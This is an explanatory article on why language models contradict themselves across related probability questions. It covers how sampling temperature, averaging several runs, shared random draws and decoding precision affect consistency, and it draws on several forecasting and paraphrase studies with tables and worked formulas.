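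The same formula can be rearranged to estimate the random part of a single run's squared violation. If averaging n runs lowers the squared violation from V₁ to Vₙ, the random part is about (V₁ − Vₙ) × n/(n − 1). In the example, (0.0675 − 0.027) × 10/9 recovers 0.045.

This works only for squared violations, not for counts of strong violations, because averaging runs can push a pair over the threshold as well as under it. If two forecasts add up to 125% on average and s is again 0.15, a single run misses the required sum by more than 0.2 about 61% of the time, assuming bell-shaped variation. The average of enough runs misses by that much nearly every time. Fluri and colleagues' estimate that randomness explains less than 20% of GPT-3.5's strong paraphrase violations is based on counts, so it is not comparable with the shares of squared violations below.

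### Yes-or-no answers at lower temperatures

With yes-or-no answers, making a model less random can create a lasting contradiction. Suppose a model says "yes" to a claim with probability p and "yes" to its negation with probability q. The answers clash when they are the same, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

If the model leans the same way on both questions, the last term is positive and the answers contradict each other more than half the time, whereas if it leans in opposite directions, they do so less than half the time. Lowering the temperature strengthens both leanings, so the first kind of pair produces contradictions more often and the second kind less often.

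The table shows how often the answers clash for two pairs, assuming the model answers in one word. The column headings give the probabilities of "yes" at T = 1.

| Temperature | "Yes" 60% to the claim, 60% to its negation | "Yes" 60% to the claim, 40% to its negation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 1 the two pairs look almost identical, and it would take many runs to tell them apart. At T = 0 the answers in one pair contradict each other on every run, while those in the other never do. If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds, the overall contradiction rate would be 50% at every temperature, even though each pair's own rate changes with temperature.

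Taking a majority vote over several runs has a similar effect. With 11 runs per question, the first pair clashes about 63% of the time, up from 52% for single answers. Averaging probabilities across runs is safer because it can't raise the expected squared violation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that the same holds for its measure, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

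### Why a chain of thought breaks this picture

The one-word formula can fail when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose a model is judging the claim from the earlier example, where it has a 40% chance of choosing an opening that leads to "No" and a 30% chance of choosing each of two openings that lead to "Yes". For the negation it has only two openings. It has a 60% chance of choosing the one that leads to "No" and a 40% chance of choosing the one that leads to "Yes".

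At T = 1 the model answers "yes" to the claim 60% of the time and to the negation 40% of the time, the same rates as the well-behaved pair in the table. But at T = 0.5 its answers clash 49% of the time, compared with 43% for that pair, and at T = 0 they always clash, because the most probable opening leads to "No" on both questions. The answer rates at T = 1 therefore aren't enough to predict how often the answers will clash at a lower temperature.

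Lowering the temperature does not reliably favour the most probable chain of thought. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering it token by token is different from making likely complete answers more likely. Each token is chosen using only its own probability, which combines the probabilities of everything that could follow it. Sampling can therefore favour a token with many unlikely continuations over a token with one likely continuation.

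For example, suppose one opening has a 44% chance and always continues the same way, while another has a 56% chance and splits evenly between two continuations. The first opening leads to the most probable complete chain, at 44% against 28% for each of the others. At T = 0.5 that chain's probability falls to 38%, and greedy decoding never produces it. Favouring likely complete chains takes a separate, slower procedure. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cites a figure of about 8.8 times the computation of ordinary sampling for Karan and Du's version on a set of maths problems.

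Temperature can also change a and b, the average forecasts in the first formula. For example, a model might give an event 5% in 60% of runs and 50% in the other 40%, depending on its reasoning, but always give the opposite outcome 77%. At T = 1 the forecasts for the event average 23%, so there is no lasting contradiction. At T = 0 the model might always answer 5%, and the two forecasts would add up to only 82%. The random variation would have become a lasting contradiction of 0.18. A split between random and lasting parts therefore applies only to the temperature used to measure it.

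### Ten forecasts from GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement on a recent GPT model. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. Prediction markets supplied 243 of the questions, and datasets such as economic statistics and share prices supplied the other 1,344. The results are averages that weight both groups equally.

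Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each original, and GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The related questions test three rules:

- Negation: the measure is the squared difference between the sum of the two forecasts and one.
- Partition: forecasts for three or more outcomes must add up to one when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. The measure is again the squared difference.
- Monotonicity: when each event in a chain implies the next, the forecasts must not fall along the chain. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, for example. The measure is the average size of any fall between neighbouring forecasts, without squaring.

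Yuan and colleagues compared one run with the average of ten. The next table shows both, along with the limit of averaging over endless runs, estimated with the formula above. The last column gives the results of a separate method that they trained to reconcile the forecasts.

| Check | One run | Average of ten runs | Estimated limit of averaging | Trained reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | 0.0072 | 0.0052 |
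| Partition | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | 0.1711 | 0.0220 |
| Monotonicity | 0.0186 | 0.0086 | – | 0.0032 |

Using ten runs instead of one reduced negation violations by 76.2%, which implies that about 85% of the squared violation in a single run was random. Partition violations fell by only 21.2%, so their random share was about 24%. Yuan and colleagues' headline comparison pools the two checks and reports a 41.5% reduction. By the same calculation, about 46% of the pooled violation would be random, which doesn't describe either check well.

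The random part is similar on the two checks, at about 0.040 for negation and 0.053 for partitions. A partition should have somewhat more noise because it has more forecasts. But the lasting part is about 24 times as large for partitions as for negation. It corresponds to forecasts that typically miss the required sum by around 0.41 for partitions, compared with 0.08 for negation.

Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 cut monotonicity violations by 53.5%, but this figure can't be converted into the share of violations due to random variation because the measure isn't squared. If all the violations came from bell-shaped noise around correctly ordered forecasts, averaging would have cut them by at least 68%. The smaller drop suggests that some of the model's forecasts are in the wrong order even on average.

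The random part here includes more than the effect of temperature, because each run made its own web searches and two runs could read different articles. The negation figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 between runs, close to the 0.15 in the worked example. Other forecasting systems vary much less. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested one on 50 events, with five runs each, and found an average standard deviation of 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. This plain average gives less weight to a few very unstable questions than the GPT-5.1 estimate does, but averaging several runs would still probably help such a system less.

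GPT-5.1 also shows signs of a small lasting problem with negation. Its single-run Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. The two scores would be equal if the forecasts for each event and its opposite added up to one. Noise alone would produce this gap only by chance, or if the forecasts for the opposites were noisier.

### How a random process can leave a lasting error

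The contrast between negation and partitions would make sense if GPT-5.1's forecasts tended to be too close to 50%. If the right forecasts for an event and its negation are 5% and 95%, forecasts of 14% and 86% still add up to 100%. With five possible outcomes, most forecasts are below 50%, so the same bias raises more forecasts than it lowers, and the total is too high.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found evidence of such a pull in earlier models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 (7B and 70B) on 24 pairs of future events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. The models had to reply with only a number. They ran the models at temperatures 0 and 1, with five repeats at 1.

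They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

For example, A might be "rainy" and B "cold". A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold but not rainy, so the probabilities of those two cases must add up to the probability that the day is rainy or cold.

The average value of an expression depended on how many more probabilities it added than subtracted. The average was close to zero when the two numbers were equal, above zero when one more was added, and further above zero when two more were added. People show the same pattern. Independent random errors that average zero could not cause it, because they would not move the expression's average away from zero.

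Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It treats a person as imagining N cases, counting how often the event happens, and combining the count with a prior expectation that favours middling probabilities. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average answer is

(1 − 2c)θ + c, where c = β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, c is 0.1, and an underlying probability of 5% becomes a forecast of 14%. The expression about A and B then averages c instead of zero. If we extend the formula to k outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the forecasts should add up to 1 + (k − 2)c. The excess over 1 is zero for an event and its opposite, but 0.3 for five outcomes when c is 0.1. Averaging more runs would not reduce this excess, because the prior affects every run.

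The theory also predicts how much the answers vary. The variance is N/(N + 2β)² × θ(1 − θ), which is highest when θ is one half and falls as θ approaches 0 or 1. The models' repeated answers followed this inverted-U shape. More imagined cases would reduce both the random variation and the pull towards 50%, and Zhu and Griffiths found that the two did improve together. GPT-4 deviated less than GPT-3.5 and varied less between repeats. Llama 2 70B also improved on 7B in both ways, and this is the only one of the two comparisons where the model sizes are known.

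The evidence for the theory itself is weaker. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results fit an older theory equally well, in which people misread some of the imagined cases. A model that answered 50% to everything would also produce the regular pattern of deviations, but not the variation.

A general pull towards 50% can't easily explain GPT-5.1's partition violations either. Yuan and colleagues tried a correction that moves every forecast away from 50%. It would turn four forecasts of 35%, totalling 140%, into four of about 25.5%, totalling 102%. But it reduced partition violations by only 4.9% and made negation violations 61% worse. Hedging may make the totals too high in some of GPT-5.1's partitions, but others must go wrong in a different way.

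Badly written partitions are also unlikely to be the main cause. A language model screened the questions, and Yuan and colleagues found no mistakes when they checked 50 approved partitions by hand. A sample of 50 is small enough that up to about 6% of the approved partitions could still be flawed, but those would have to miss the required sum by about 1.7 each to account for the whole lasting part.

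### Reconciling the forecasts

Averaging runs of one question gives a model no information about the related questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the related questions together, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and revise each forecast. The training rewarded forecasts that matched the outcomes, obeyed the rules and stayed close to the originals.

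The method cut negation violations by 88.9%, partition violations by 90.2% and monotonicity violations by 82.5%. Its partition score of 0.022 is far below the 0.171 that averaging could reach, so the method must have removed lasting contradictions.

It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs, but this difference could be due to chance. Its clear advantage over averaging is greater consistency.

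Perfect consistency is easy to impose, but it may not make forecasts more accurate. Changing GPT-5.1's forecasts just enough to obey every rule improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and the rules and asked it to revise them, the revised forecasts obeyed every rule but had a 4.0% worse Brier score. If a model forecasts a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, the forecasts contradict each other, but the rule doesn't show which one to change.

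The written reasoning seems to help with that choice. When Yuan and colleagues trained a version without it, training still removed most violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, compared with 9.3% with the reasoning. When they instead dropped the reward for consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, but partition violations fell by 67% rather than 90%. This training can therefore make a model more accurate while leaving it much less consistent than it could be.

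### A model that barely varies

Andrews and Sarkar found that almost all the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was lasting. They gave the model 60 days of a share's returns and asked it about 14 possible events the next day, such as the return falling within a certain range. They asked each question separately, five times, at temperature 1.

The measure of inconsistency was the guaranteed profit a trader could make per dollar of total bets. In one example, the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a bet on the combined range makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens. Across the 100 cases, the guaranteed profit averaged only about 0.2 cents, but it was at least 0.1 cents in 48 of them.

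Averaging up to five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Answers can therefore be highly repeatable even without greedy decoding. The task may partly explain this, since a model can calculate a forecast from a table of returns in much the same way each time. News events leave more room for different reasoning.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, so its contradictions came largely from answering the questions one at a time.

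### Rewording the question instead of repeating it

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated unstable answers from persistent contradictions in seven recent models by changing the wording between runs. The test uses the law of total probability. If z stands for the possible states of something unknown, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

One problem is to estimate the chance that a textile plant will close, based on conflicting reports from sources that may be careful or careless. The correct chance that a certain newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

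The models answered each part in a separate session. Potash compared the direct answer for P(X) with the value calculated from the model's answers to the parts. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model's answers to the parts gave 30.7% for the plant but its direct answer was 35%, the residual would be about 0.2.

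Some problems used exact numbers, while others used words such as "usually". Besides the newspaper problems, some were about diagnosing a machine fault, some about claims that are true only if several smaller claims are all true, and some about the effect of an intervention.

Potash uses three wordings for a subset of problems, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The spread between the three residuals measures rewording noise. An average of three residuals contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that third from the mean of the squared averages. The square root of what remains is the persistent residual.

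The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for the persistent residual in brackets. The mean residual is calculated from 90 problems in one wording, and the next two columns from the smaller set with three wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
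| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. Their direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively, compared with 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference between the top two could be due to chance, but both were clearly more consistent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

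Gemini and GLM show why the split is useful. They have the same mean residual and similar rewording noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is well above zero and GLM's may be zero. DeepSeek has a median residual of only 0.013 but is persistently wrong on a few problems. The persistent part makes up 44% of its squared residual, the largest share of any model.

Most of the persistent residuals varied from problem to problem. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its calculated ones, and Haiku's tended to be higher, but these tendencies explain little of the total residual. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would therefore not fix the residuals.

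All seven models had mean residuals of at most 0.055 on the newspaper and fault problems that gave exact numbers. The hardest problems combined several claims with verbal descriptions. On these, Gemini's mean residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. The models almost always passed the intervention problems. Both notable failures were on one problem about battery charging. DeepSeek and GLM each gave the rate seen among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge a certain way, instead of the rate expected if all the batteries were charged that way.

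Within every model, direct answers with larger residuals were also less accurate. Depending on the model, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for answers with residuals above 0.5 as for those with residuals of at most 0.1. This is partly unavoidable, since two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth.

Models that reasoned at greater length were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. Comparing different companies' models is weak evidence, so Potash also compared each model's answers across three wordings of the same problem. None of the seven models was more or less consistent on the wording that led it to reason for longer. This doesn't contradict Gu and Chen's finding that high reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, because they changed the reasoning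 setting, whereas Potash compared natural differences in length at one setting.

Rewording noise does not measure the effect of temperature. Potash asked each wording once and did not control the temperature, which most reasoning models don't let users set. Answers to two wordings may differ because of random sampling or because the wording changed, and one answer per wording isn't enough to tell which. A model that always gave the same answer to the same wording could still have high rewording noise.

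GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer to an identical prompt, but its forecasts became much less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." This suggests that a model can show little random variation and still contradict itself. Potash suggests that averaging several samples would reduce GLM's inconsistency. It probably would if the samples used different wordings, but asking the same question again might not help.

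Potash tested no older GPT model, so GPT-6.1 Sol's low residual is not evidence that GPT models have improved since GPT-4 or GPT-5. The comparison between Opus and Haiku fits the idea that larger models contradict themselves less, but Anthropic has not published the two models' sizes, and they may also differ in training.

### Are larger models' errors more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors in a similar way, but they compared answers with the truth instead of with one another. For a forecast, the decomposition is

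average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Despite its name, error-incoherence does not measure logical consistency. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero, even if that answer contradicts its answers to related questions.

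The true probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, so a + b − 1 equals the sum of the two forecasts' biases. If the biases are equal and opposite, they cancel. For example, a model that always gives 70% and 30% when both true probabilities are 50% is wrong but consistent. Random variation does not cancel like this when the model answers the questions separately, so lower variance always reduces the expected squared violation, while lower bias may not.

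Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 30 answers per question. They measured difficulty by the length of the 32B model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance (random error) fell with size. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Variance and bias (systematic error) both fell on those questions, but bias fell faster.

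If the same happened with related forecasts, larger models would contradict themselves less on hard questions, and averaging would remove a larger share of the remaining contradictions. This is only a possibility, because Hägele and colleagues did not test related questions. They did test averaging, using o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as the formula for violations predicts.

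A rising random share of error is not necessarily alarming. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has very little error even though nearly all of it is random. For comparing models, the absolute sizes of the variance and bias are more useful than the ratio between them.

Hägele and colleagues also found that errors were more random when models reasoned for longer, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this could happen with any model, because a question may have only one or two answers that a short argument could plausibly support but many that a long one could. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly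 reduced the random share of error for all the models tested except Claude Sonnet 4.

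## Experiments that change the temperature

Lowering the temperature usually makes a model give the same answer more often when a question is repeated. Changing the temperature between 0 and about 1 has little effect on accuracy. Most temperature experiments measure either repeatability or accuracy. Very few ask related questions at several temperatures and check whether the answers are consistent with each other, and their results disagree.

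### How often the same answer comes back

Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had language models label descriptions of app updates in one task and product reviews in another. They ran each model three times at each temperature and scored the consistency of its labels from 0 to 1.

GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed with temperature. On the app updates, it scored 0.970 at temperature 0, 0.980 at 0.5, 0.979 at 1 and 0.968 at 1.5. Mistral Large fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 on the same task, and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews. At temperature 2, the models' outputs often differed so much from the required format that Nowak and colleagues could not use them.

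The two models may have reacted so differently to temperature because GPT-4.1 gave its most likely labels higher probabilities. Suppose a model gives one of two possible labels a probability of 99.9% at T = 1. By the temperature formula, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers this to 99.0%, and three runs still agree about 97% of the time. If the model starts at 90%, the probability falls to 81%, and three runs agree only about 54% of the time. Nowak and colleagues also fixed the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, in their main runs. If they did the same here, and this made runs more repeatable for GPT-4.1 than for Mistral Large, it would have hidden some of GPT-4.1's randomness.

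The same temperature setting doesn't produce the same amount of randomness in every model. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which used GPT models to label unhelpful patterns of thinking, reports that GPT-4o varied more between runs at 0.7 than GPT-4 did. The researchers avoided temperature 0 because a model might then return the same label every time whether the text strongly supported that label or the model only slightly favored it over the others.

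*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) covers the widest temperature range, from 0.2 to 2, using forecasting questions. As temperature rose across this range, agreement between repeated answers to the same question fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. At a temperature of 2, accuracy fell to 33%, and 8% of responses had no usable answer.

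The model's average stated confidence stayed near 50% at every temperature, so it was always overconfident. This stability doesn't establish that temperature leaves lasting contradictions unchanged. Those contradictions depend on average forecasts, but the stated confidence refers to whichever answer the model gave on each run, and an average over all questions can hide changes in opposite directions.

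*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller test with five runs at each temperature, also found that fewer answers changed at lower temperatures, with no clear effect on accuracy. The amount of variation at a given temperature also depends on the test. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took three samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. All three agreed on 75% of the questions in one small check and 93% in another.

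### Whether the answers are right

The most careful test of accuracy used 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, counted an answer as complete recall if it gave every verified version and nothing false. They ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same. The last column of the table below converts the percentages into numbers of questions.

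| Model | Complete recall, T = 1 | Complete recall, T = 0 | Net change at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.00% | 15.81% | −2 questions |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.66% | 20.93% | +3 questions |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.67% | 22.49% | −2 questions |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.79% | 11.33% | −5 questions |

None of the changes was statistically significant in a paired test of gains against losses (p ≥ 0.53 for each).

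An average can stay stable while results on many individual questions change. Gemma 4 31B could reach that figure with a net change of five only if its results changed on at least about 40 questions, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out.

Other tests also found little effect on quality. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B looked for contradictions inside documents, and each did about as well at temperature 0.5 as at 1. At 1, they wrongly picked out more sentences from documents that contained no contradiction.

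Google recommends a temperature of 1 for Gemini 3 and warns in its developer guide that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) cites this guidance. The researchers had used 0.7 for a set of physics questions, so they repeated the test at 1, with 30 runs per question. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro narrowed but did not disappear, and the same questions remained difficult. Google had replaced the original Pro model by then, which could explain part of the narrowing.

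These experiments don't measure logical consistency, because they assess each question separately. Nowak and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same text the same labels each time. Pan and colleagues compared each answer with an answer key. Neither comparison would detect a contradiction between answers to different questions, such as a model giving 26 August as Mother Teresa's date of birth but agreeing that she was born in July.

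### Related questions at different temperatures

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 related questions and found that temperature had no significant effect on consistency. Two other studies tested paraphrases at different temperatures.

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, used moral questions. They took 10,000 of them, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The scoring took three further steps:

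1. A language model read each question and answer and wrote down the moral rule behind the answer, for instance that people should keep their promises.
2. Another program turned each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A formula turned the distances between the rules for one question into a consistency score, where higher means more consistent.

The highest score was 0.681. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, but consistency rose with size among five models from Meta's older OPT family.

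When Bonagiri and colleagues raised the temperature, answers to the same question agreed less often, but agreement across paraphrases hardly changed. They conclude that changing the sampling method does not improve consistency. Perhaps differences in wording already caused so much disagreement that extra randomness added little. Their score measures similarity, so it can be low even when two rules don't contradict each other. For example, a person can usually follow both "Tell your friends the truth" and "Spare your friends' feelings."

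de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, got a different result. They gave small open models pairs of paraphrased requests and measured how similar the two responses were. Similarity was highest at temperature 0.

Both results may be right. De Mijolla and colleagues compared whole responses, so two responses with the same content could look less similar because they used different words, while the moral rules leave out most of the wording. Temperature could therefore affect a model's wording much more than its position, though neither study tested this, and the studies used different questions and models.

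*Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023) tested whether models stand by an answer when a user challenges it. It found no clear pattern across temperatures, and lower temperatures sometimes made models change their answers more often. A model that changes its answer has contradicted itself, but this differs from answering separate questions inconsistently, because the challenge gives the model a reason to reconsider.

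There seems to be no comparable experiment for implication and transitivity. A good one would present every question separately, use the same number of runs at each temperature, and report violations both for single runs and for averages across runs. Without the averages, readers could not tell whether a lower temperature had removed a contradiction or only reduced the noise around it.

### Sharing the random draws

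de Mijolla and colleagues also developed a way to make answers to different questions agree more often without lowering the temperature. Normally the software makes new random draws for every answer. If a model has a 60% chance of "Yes" and a 40% chance of "No" on both of two paraphrases, its answers agree only 52% of the time, even though it treats the paraphrases identically. If the software uses the same draws for both, they always agree.

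The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random number g_i for every token, using the Gumbel distribution, a fixed bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
2. Choose the token with the highest value of log p_i + g_i, where p_i is its probability. This selects each token with exactly the probability p_i, so it is an ordinary random draw in another form.
3. Give the chosen token a new random number, adjust the others, and choose the next token in the same way.
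4. For the next question, start again with the same random numbers and the same stored replacements.

Suppose the draws are 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". With probabilities of 60% and 40%, "Yes" scores −0.31 and "No" scores −0.02, so the answer is "No". If a paraphrase changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the scores are −0.40 and 0.10, and the answer is still "No".

The two sets of probabilities do not have to match exactly. If they are p and q, the chance that both answers choose token k is

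p_k q_k / (p_k q_k + Σ_{i≠k} max(p_i q_k, q_i p_k))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall chance of agreement. If the model splits 60–40 between two answers on one paraphrase and 50–50 on the other, its answers agree 90% of the time with shared draws and 50% with separate ones.

The adjustment in step 3 is necessary because the losing tokens tend to have low random numbers. Reusing those numbers unchanged would make the same tokens too likely to lose again. The solution is easiest to see as a race. Let E_i = exp(−g_i), and let token i finish at time E_i / p_i. The first to finish wins, which gives the same winner as step 2. If the winner finishes at time t, each of the others has used up t × p_i of its E_i, so the software subtracts that amount:

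new E_i = E_i − t × p_i

However long a token has already waited, its remaining wait has the same distribution as a new wait. Within any single answer, the adjusted numbers are therefore as random as new draws. They also stay close to the old numbers, so two answers tend to use the same words, even if at different points.

The table shows how similar the responses to 300 pairs of paraphrased requests were at temperature 1, as scored by a model trained to compare meanings. For the last column, de Mijolla and colleagues also combined the token probabilities from several rewordings before each draw. Combining them takes more computation and changes the model's probabilities, while sharing the draws has no noticeable effect on either.

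| Model | Separate draws | Shared draws | Shared draws and combined rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 86.3 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B (base model) | 72.0 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 71.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |

The base models gained about nine points from shared random draws, and the models trained to follow instructions, which had less room to improve, gained about two. De Mijolla and colleagues had to cut the temperature roughly in half to get the same benefit from temperature alone. Sharing draws has no effect at temperature 0, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

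Style also became more uniform. On 20 programming questions, the chance that two of Mistral 7B's responses both opened directly with code, or both opened with something else, rose from 50% to 73%.

Making answers match is the right goal for paraphrases, but it can be the wrong one for a claim and its negation. The model in the earlier example, when answering in one word, says "yes" to a claim 60% of the time and to its negation 40% of the time. With separate draws, its two answers contradict each other 48% of the time. With shared draws, this rises to 80%, because a draw that favours "yes" on one question also favours it on the other. De Mijolla and colleagues did not test negation.

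For forecasts, the effect depends on how the shared draws link the two answers. If the forecasts average a and b, each with variance s², and r is the correlation between them, the expected squared violations are

negation: (a + b − 1)² + 2s²(1 + r)

paraphrase: (a − b)² + 2s²(1 − r)

Sharing draws changes r but not a or b, so it cannot remove a lasting contradiction. It reduces the random part for paraphrases if r is positive, and for negation if r is negative. A negative r could arise if the shared draws led the model to the same view of the event in both chains of thought, since a higher forecast for the event would then come with a lower one for its opposite. But if the shared draws only made the model favour the same number twice, r would be positive and the violations would grow.

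The method also requires control over how the software chooses tokens, which anyone running an open model has but people using a hosted model generally do not.

### Why temperature zero still varies

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much hosted models' verdicts on other models' responses still vary at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%.

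The paper attributes the remaining flips to rounding and to the way servers group requests. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. The format bfloat16, which many language models use, can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Real systems often keep more digits during a sum, which reduces the errors but does not remove them.

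The order in which a chip adds numbers can change from one run to the next because servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a group can affect how the chip divides up its sums, so an answer may depend on how busy the server is.

Such tiny differences usually have no effect, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost tied. De Mijolla and colleagues reported exact ties in their greedy runs and attributed them to the limited precision of bfloat16.

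These differences are more likely to change a long chain of thought than a short answer, and one changed token alters the context for every token after it. If one token in 10,000 were so nearly tied with another candidate that it changed, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of containing a change, and a 10,000-token chain of thought would have about a 63% chance.

A model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several hosts. These hosts may run the same model at different levels of precision and set different limits on output length. For DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, one host cut off output at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. Akimitsu excluded the hosts with low limits where possible,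 but a user who doesn't could mistake a change of host for randomness in the model.

Each model answered four versions of every problem five times, with the temperature set to 0. On average, the final answer changed about 0.65 times over the five runs. Several of the models do not use the temperature setting, so some of that variation did not occur under greedy decoding.

### Models that ignore or refuse the setting

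Akimitsu cites Microsoft's documentation, which lists temperature as unsupported in OpenAI's reasoning models. The same list includes top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, and access to token probabilities. According to Akimitsu, this applies to the o-series and every version of GPT-5. OpenAI's own service returns an error when a request sets the temperature, but OpenRouter accepts the request.

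Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request with the temperature set to 1.5 and got a normal six-token answer. This shows OpenRouter accepts the setting. It is weaker evidence that the setting has no effect, because a very short answer can easily look normal even if the model does run at 1.5.

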